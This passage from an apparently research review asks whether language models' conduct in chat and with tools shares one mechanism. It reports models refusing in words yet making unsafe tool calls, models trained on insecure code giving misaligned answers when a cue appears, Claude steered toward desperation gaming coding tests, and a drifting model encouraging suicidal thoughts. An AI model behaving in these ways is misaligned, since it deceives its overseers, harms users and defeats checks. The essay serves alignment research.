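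| Same-situation conflict | In a single run, the model refuses in words and carries out the request anyway | A contradiction that no profile across situations can explain | A model that says it can't open patient records in the same run in which it opens them |

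## Checking whether one mechanism produces both kinds of conduct

A stable profile shows that a model responds to each situation in a regular way, but not how it produces the responses. Model J, for example, refused more than its group when a person was involved and less when nobody was. It might have one system that weighs features of the situation, such as the presence of a person, in both chat and tool work. Or it might have two habits, one for chat and one for tools, with the context determining which one applies.

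Under CAPS, the first claim is true of people, because a single network produces all their behaviour. A language model's weights produce all its output under both hypotheses, so the shared weights don't show which is correct. The hypotheses differ on whether the same things govern its conduct in chat and its conduct with tools, and the answer may be "partly".

The invented refusal rates below show how both hypotheses can fit the same profile.

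| Situation | One system | Two habits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat, request names nobody who would be harmed | 60% | 60% |
| Chat, request names someone who would be harmed | 90% | 90% |
| Tools, request names nobody who would be harmed | 20% | 20% |
| Tools, request names someone who would be harmed | 50% | 20% |

The one-system model has a base refusal rate of 60 per cent, which rises by 30 points if the request names a victim and falls by 40 if the model has tools. In the two-habits model, naming a victim changes the refusal rate in chat, but with tools the model refuses 20 per cent of requests regardless of their content. The two models therefore differ only when the request names a victim and the model has tools. A researcher who measures only the other three situations will find the same profile in both models, however often she repeats the measurement.

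Three tests can help to tell the hypotheses apart:

- *New combinations:* estimate the effect of each feature in some situations and predict what the model does when the features occur together in a new way.
- *Training:* train the model in one setting and measure whether its behaviour changes in the other.
- *Internal representations:* change something inside the model that controls its behaviour in one setting and see whether its behaviour in the other changes too.

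### Predicting new combinations

The last row of the table is a simple version of the first test. A refusal rate near 50 per cent would support the one-system hypothesis, and one near 20 per cent would support two habits. Neither result would be conclusive. The model could have learned two separate habits that each add 30 points for a victim, which would also produce a rate near 50 per cent. A rate near 20 per cent could still come from a single network, because the effects of its features don't have to add up, as the CAPS simulation showed. The test becomes more informative as more combinations are predicted correctly.

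Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, measured how features of a request affect whether a model uses a tool. They gave seven small open-weight models a tool for fetching web pages, and included a web address with every request. They split each of 147 harmful requests into a topic (such as a controlled substance), an operation (such as explaining how to produce it) and a modifier (such as "step by step"), and tested all eight combinations of keeping or neutralising each part. Neutralising the operation changed the rate of tool calls by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the modifier.

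So most of these models don't call a tool just because they have one. But the effect of the operation ranged from 40 points in Llama-3.2-3B to −6 in Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B called the tool for only 8 per cent of the original harmful requests, but when it made no call, it often gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge. Not using a tool is therefore a poor measure of refusal. Since the researchers measured all eight combinations and always supplied the tool, their results don't show whether effects found in chat predict behaviour with tools.

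Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each in three matched versions: one for chat, one for ordinary tool use and one that pressured the model to use its tools. They used fixed rules to identify unsafe tool calls, such as a request for protected patient data. Five open-weight models each received 384 harmful requests in all three versions.

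With ordinary tool prompts, a model made an unsafe call on between 10 and 52 per cent of the requests it had refused in chat. To find out whether refusing in chat predicts whether a model will make an unsafe call, we also need the rate for requests it didn't refuse, which we can calculate from Gupta and colleagues' results. Llama refused 76.0 per cent of requests in chat. It made an unsafe call on 22.9 per cent of those requests and on 28.9 per cent of all requests. The rate for the requests it didn't refuse is therefore (28.9 − 0.760 × 22.9) / 0.240, or about 48 per cent.

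| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call if refused in chat | Unsafe call if not refused in chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |

In all five models, a refusal in chat goes with fewer unsafe calls. The difference is large in Llama, but small enough in Qwen and Command R that it could be due to chance. If the two kinds of conduct had nothing in common, there should be no difference.

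This is some evidence for a shared system, but the matched requests also shared a system prompt. In Gemma, adding safety instructions lowered the share of chat refusals that turned into unsafe tool calls from 25 to 3 per cent. If the instructions also made Gemma refuse more in chat, they would link its behaviour in the two settings even if a separate habit governed each and both habits responded to the instructions. Researchers could check this by comparing only requests with the same system prompt. The wording also differed between the settings, because the tool versions named particular tools, so the link may be stronger than these figures suggest.

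### Training in one setting and measuring the other

If one system governs both settings, training in chat should also change what the model does with tools. Nawal and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, then measured how often they called the web tool for such requests. In three combinations of model and training recipe, the trained model called the tool less often for harmful requests but kept using it for harmless ones.

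The training did transfer, but some unsafe calls remained, and the researchers ran each training recipe only once. Comparing chat training with direct training on tool tasks would show how much transferred. Suppose chat training raises a model's refusal rate with tools from 30 to 50 per cent, and the same number of tool examples would have raised it to 80. Chat training then achieves 20 of the 50 points gained by direct training, or 40 per cent. A figure near 100 per cent would suggest that one system governs conduct in both settings, while a figure near 0 would suggest two separate habits. Researchers should also train on tool tasks and test in chat, since transfer may work better in one direction than the other.

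Work on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general, provides stronger evidence for separate habits. The original experiments, however, seem to point to one system, because models trained to write insecure code without warning the user also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that the result changes when the training also includes ordinary helpful conversations. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of these conversations and insecure code. They then asked the models questions such as how to make a quick buck, with either no system prompt or one telling the model to format its answer as a Python string (a piece of text in a program). The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

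| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, no system prompt | GPT-4o, Python prompt | GPT-4.1, no system prompt | GPT-4.1, Python prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | below 0.4 | 22.3 | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% | below 0.4 | 25.0 | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

Even when only a tenth of the training data was ordinary conversation, the models behaved well in ordinary conversation but badly when the prompt resembled the code they had been trained on. Training on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 good conversations gave a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues note that MacDiarmid and colleagues also found context-dependent misconduct in 2025, in a model that had later been trained on human feedback.

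Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds a statement to the training prompts saying that the bad behaviour is acceptable. This is meant to make the model connect the behaviour with the statement instead of adopting it generally. Anthropic has used the method in training its own models. In the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, it prevented misaligned answers to ordinary prompts, but the models could still give such answers when a prompt included the statement or a similar one, even one with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller, but didn't disappear, when the models were trained on answers they had written themselves or on examples that included reasoning.

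Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models can learn "conditional personas". Their results fit the two-habits hypothesis well, although most answers were acceptable even with the Python prompt, so the cue makes unacceptable answers more likely but doesn't guarantee them. The models had no tools in these tests. Adding tools changes a prompt far more than asking for a Python string does, so tools could plausibly serve as a cue, but that remains to be shown for each model.

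Together with the original experiments, these results suggest that training partly determines whether a model's behaviour in two settings comes from one system or two separate habits. A change in one setting may spread to the other if the training examples don't reward treating them differently, but a model rewarded for good behaviour in chat and bad behaviour in code can learn to distinguish the two settings.

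### Changing an internal representation

While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait, for example by averaging the activations over friendly answers and subtracting the average over hostile ones. They can then steer the model by adding the direction to its activations. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed using such directions, which they called persona vectors, to monitor and control a model's character traits.

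Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, did this for the Big Five across many situations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each trait, they collected 500 pairs of opposite reactions to the same situation and looked for features that were active in one reaction but not the other. They then steered one feature per trait in a model with 8 billion parameters while it advised users on everyday situations. The table gives the percentage of valid answers in which the model chose the advice higher in the trait.

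| Trait | Steered down | Not steered | Steered up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeableness | 62.8 | 70.5 | 78.5 |
| Conscientiousness | 82.9 | 87.0 | 90.4 |
| Extraversion | 39.7 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| Neuroticism | 10.2 | 21.2 | 44.1 |
| Openness | 51.6 | 52.1 | 54.4 |

All five features had the expected effect, though the effect for openness was tiny. These effects are averages over all the situations, so a feature could have had a strong effect in some and none in others. Testing the one-system hypothesis requires results for each kind of situation, including work with tools, which the study didn't cover.

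A study of individual neurons seems to be evidence against a single mechanism. In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) told two models to express one end of a trait or the other while answering questions on 30 topics. They used the term "persona neurons" for neurons that were active more often at one end than at the other. The persona neurons for a single trait differed between topics, and the largest of these differences were about as big as the differences between traits.

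This may not mean that each topic has a separate mechanism, because the comparison is uneven. The researchers took the distance between the two topics that were furthest apart, out of 435 possible pairs of the thirty topics, while the five traits form only 10 pairs. The differences between topics weren't just noise, since similar topics had similar neurons, but they may partly reflect what the answers were about instead of how the model expressed the trait.

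Wei and colleagues' steering results suggest that much of the mechanism is shared. Their method, which picks neurons to suit the topic, scored 9.59 out of 10 on one test of how well a model expressed the intended traits, while an older method that ignores the topic scored 9.43. On a harder test, the scores were 9.26 and 9.09. If each topic needed its own neurons, the older method should have scored much lower.

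Gupta and colleagues compared chat and tool use directly. They looked for a refusal direction in each model by subtracting its average activations on harmless chat requests from those on harmful ones. In four of the five models, activation along this direction was lower when the model had tools. In all five, a randomly chosen run with an unsafe tool call usually had lower activation than a randomly chosen run without one (76 to 86 per cent of the time, depending on the model).

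The researchers then raised the activation in tool runs to its level in the matching chat run. This prevented fewer than half of the unsafe calls in most models, with a range of 13 to 90 per cent. It usually did so by stopping the model from calling any tool, and rarely by leading it to make a safer call.

This doesn't show that refusal in chat and caution with tools share only part of a mechanism, because the direction didn't reliably control refusal even in chat. Removing it should make a model refuse less. It did so in Command R and, more weakly, in Mistral and Llama, but Qwen and Gemma refused more. Researchers need to show that a direction controls behaviour in one setting before they can learn much from its failure to do so in the other.

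Nawal and colleagues also found a text-refusal direction with the tool removed, then steered along it as the model decided whether to call the tool. They subtracted the effect of steering along a random direction to account for the disturbance that any steering causes. The rate of tool calls changed in four of the seven models, but by different amounts and not always the same way. So the two decisions are connected in some models, but steering a model towards refusing in text does not reliably make it refuse to call the tool.

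A larger model provides better evidence of a shared mechanism. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and used its activations on the stories to find a direction for each emotion. They then used these directions to steer the model in conversation and in coding tasks. Some coding tasks tempted it to cheat, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but gives wrong answers in other cases.

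Steering towards "desperate" made Claude cheat more often, sometimes with no sign of emotion in what it wrote, and made its replies harsher in conversation. Steering away from "calm" also made it harsher and less inclined to flatter the user, and in one coding task it led Claude to write excitedly about cheating and then cheat. The directions came from stories, so they weren't specific to either setting, yet they affected both. The effects also differed between settings, as we would expect from a CAPS network. However, emotions are only one influence on conduct, and a model could have a shared response to desperation alongside separate habits for refusing requests.

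Within agentic work, too, different traits may share a mechanism. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered an open-weight model along directions for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference. Over 1,800 runs, the directions mainly affected whether the model acted by itself or asked the user. Steering towards autonomy cut its questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and raised its other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. The obvious next step is to test whether the same direction makes the model more independent in ordinary conversation.

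Yap's study also shows why finding a pattern in the activations isn't enough. The directions for risk-taking and eagerness to use tools predicted their traits equally well, but only the tool-use direction steered the model towards new actions, while the risk-taking direction suppressed what the model was already doing. Similarly, the activation that Gupta and colleagues measured can predict unsafe calls without being their main cause.

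### One character or many

The case for a single character rests on models' activations as well as their stable behaviour. For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had three open-weight models play 275 roles and compared the activations. In each model, the roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the model's default character, the helpful assistant that developers train it to be. Steering the activations towards the assistant made the models more helpful and harmless, and steering away made them more willing to take on another identity.

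However, the models didn't always stay in their default character. Coding and how-to questions kept them close to it, while users in emotional distress and questions about the model's own nature tended to move them away. In a conversation with a simulated user in distress, one model drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. The researchers could counteract this drift by keeping the model's activations within the normal range. They conclude that training ties models only loosely to the assistant character.

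On this view, a model has one character that it can gradually lose. That may explain some bad behaviour in long conversations, but it doesn't obviously explain bad behaviour when the model uses tools. A model that politely enters a false invoice may be as close to the default assistant as one that politely refuses. To find out, researchers would have to measure activations along the axis during tool tasks and compare runs in which the model breaks the rules with runs in which it follows them.

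On the other reading, it is a mistake to ask what the model's character is. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author and the assistant to a character in its novel. An author can write many characters without sharing any of their personalities, so a helpful adviser in chat and a reckless clerk with tools might be two characters produced by the same model. This explains the conditional personas in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments more easily than a single character that is unusually sensitive to Python.

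A model could have several identities and still be like people. Harry and Feng draw on identity economics, which holds that a person belongs to several social categories, such as employee and parent, and follows the norms of whichever one the situation activates. They propose simulating people by first selecting an identity and then having a language model act it out. A model with two habits would work in much the same way, and whether to call the result one person with two roles or two characters is partly a choice of words.

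The two readings still make different predictions. Training that greatly changed a model's conduct in chat but did not change its conduct with tools at all would be evidence against the one-character reading, provided that a similar amount of training on tool tasks could change how the model used tools. The evidence would be stronger if the effects of features in chat also failed to predict what the model did with tools, and if a representation that reliably controlled refusal in chat had no effect on tool calls. A defender of the reading could explain away any one of these results, but would have difficulty explaining away all three.

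The many-characters reading would be hard to defend if a change made in either setting regularly carried over to the other at nearly full strength, and no change of context brought the old behaviour back. The second condition is hard to establish because nobody can try every context, and the models in *Conditional misalignment* also looked well behaved until the researchers tried the right cue. Supporters of many characters can always say that another one has not yet been cued, and supporters of one character can always say that it is reacting to a feature nobody has noticed. To make either claim testable, its supporters have to name the cue or the feature before the experiment.
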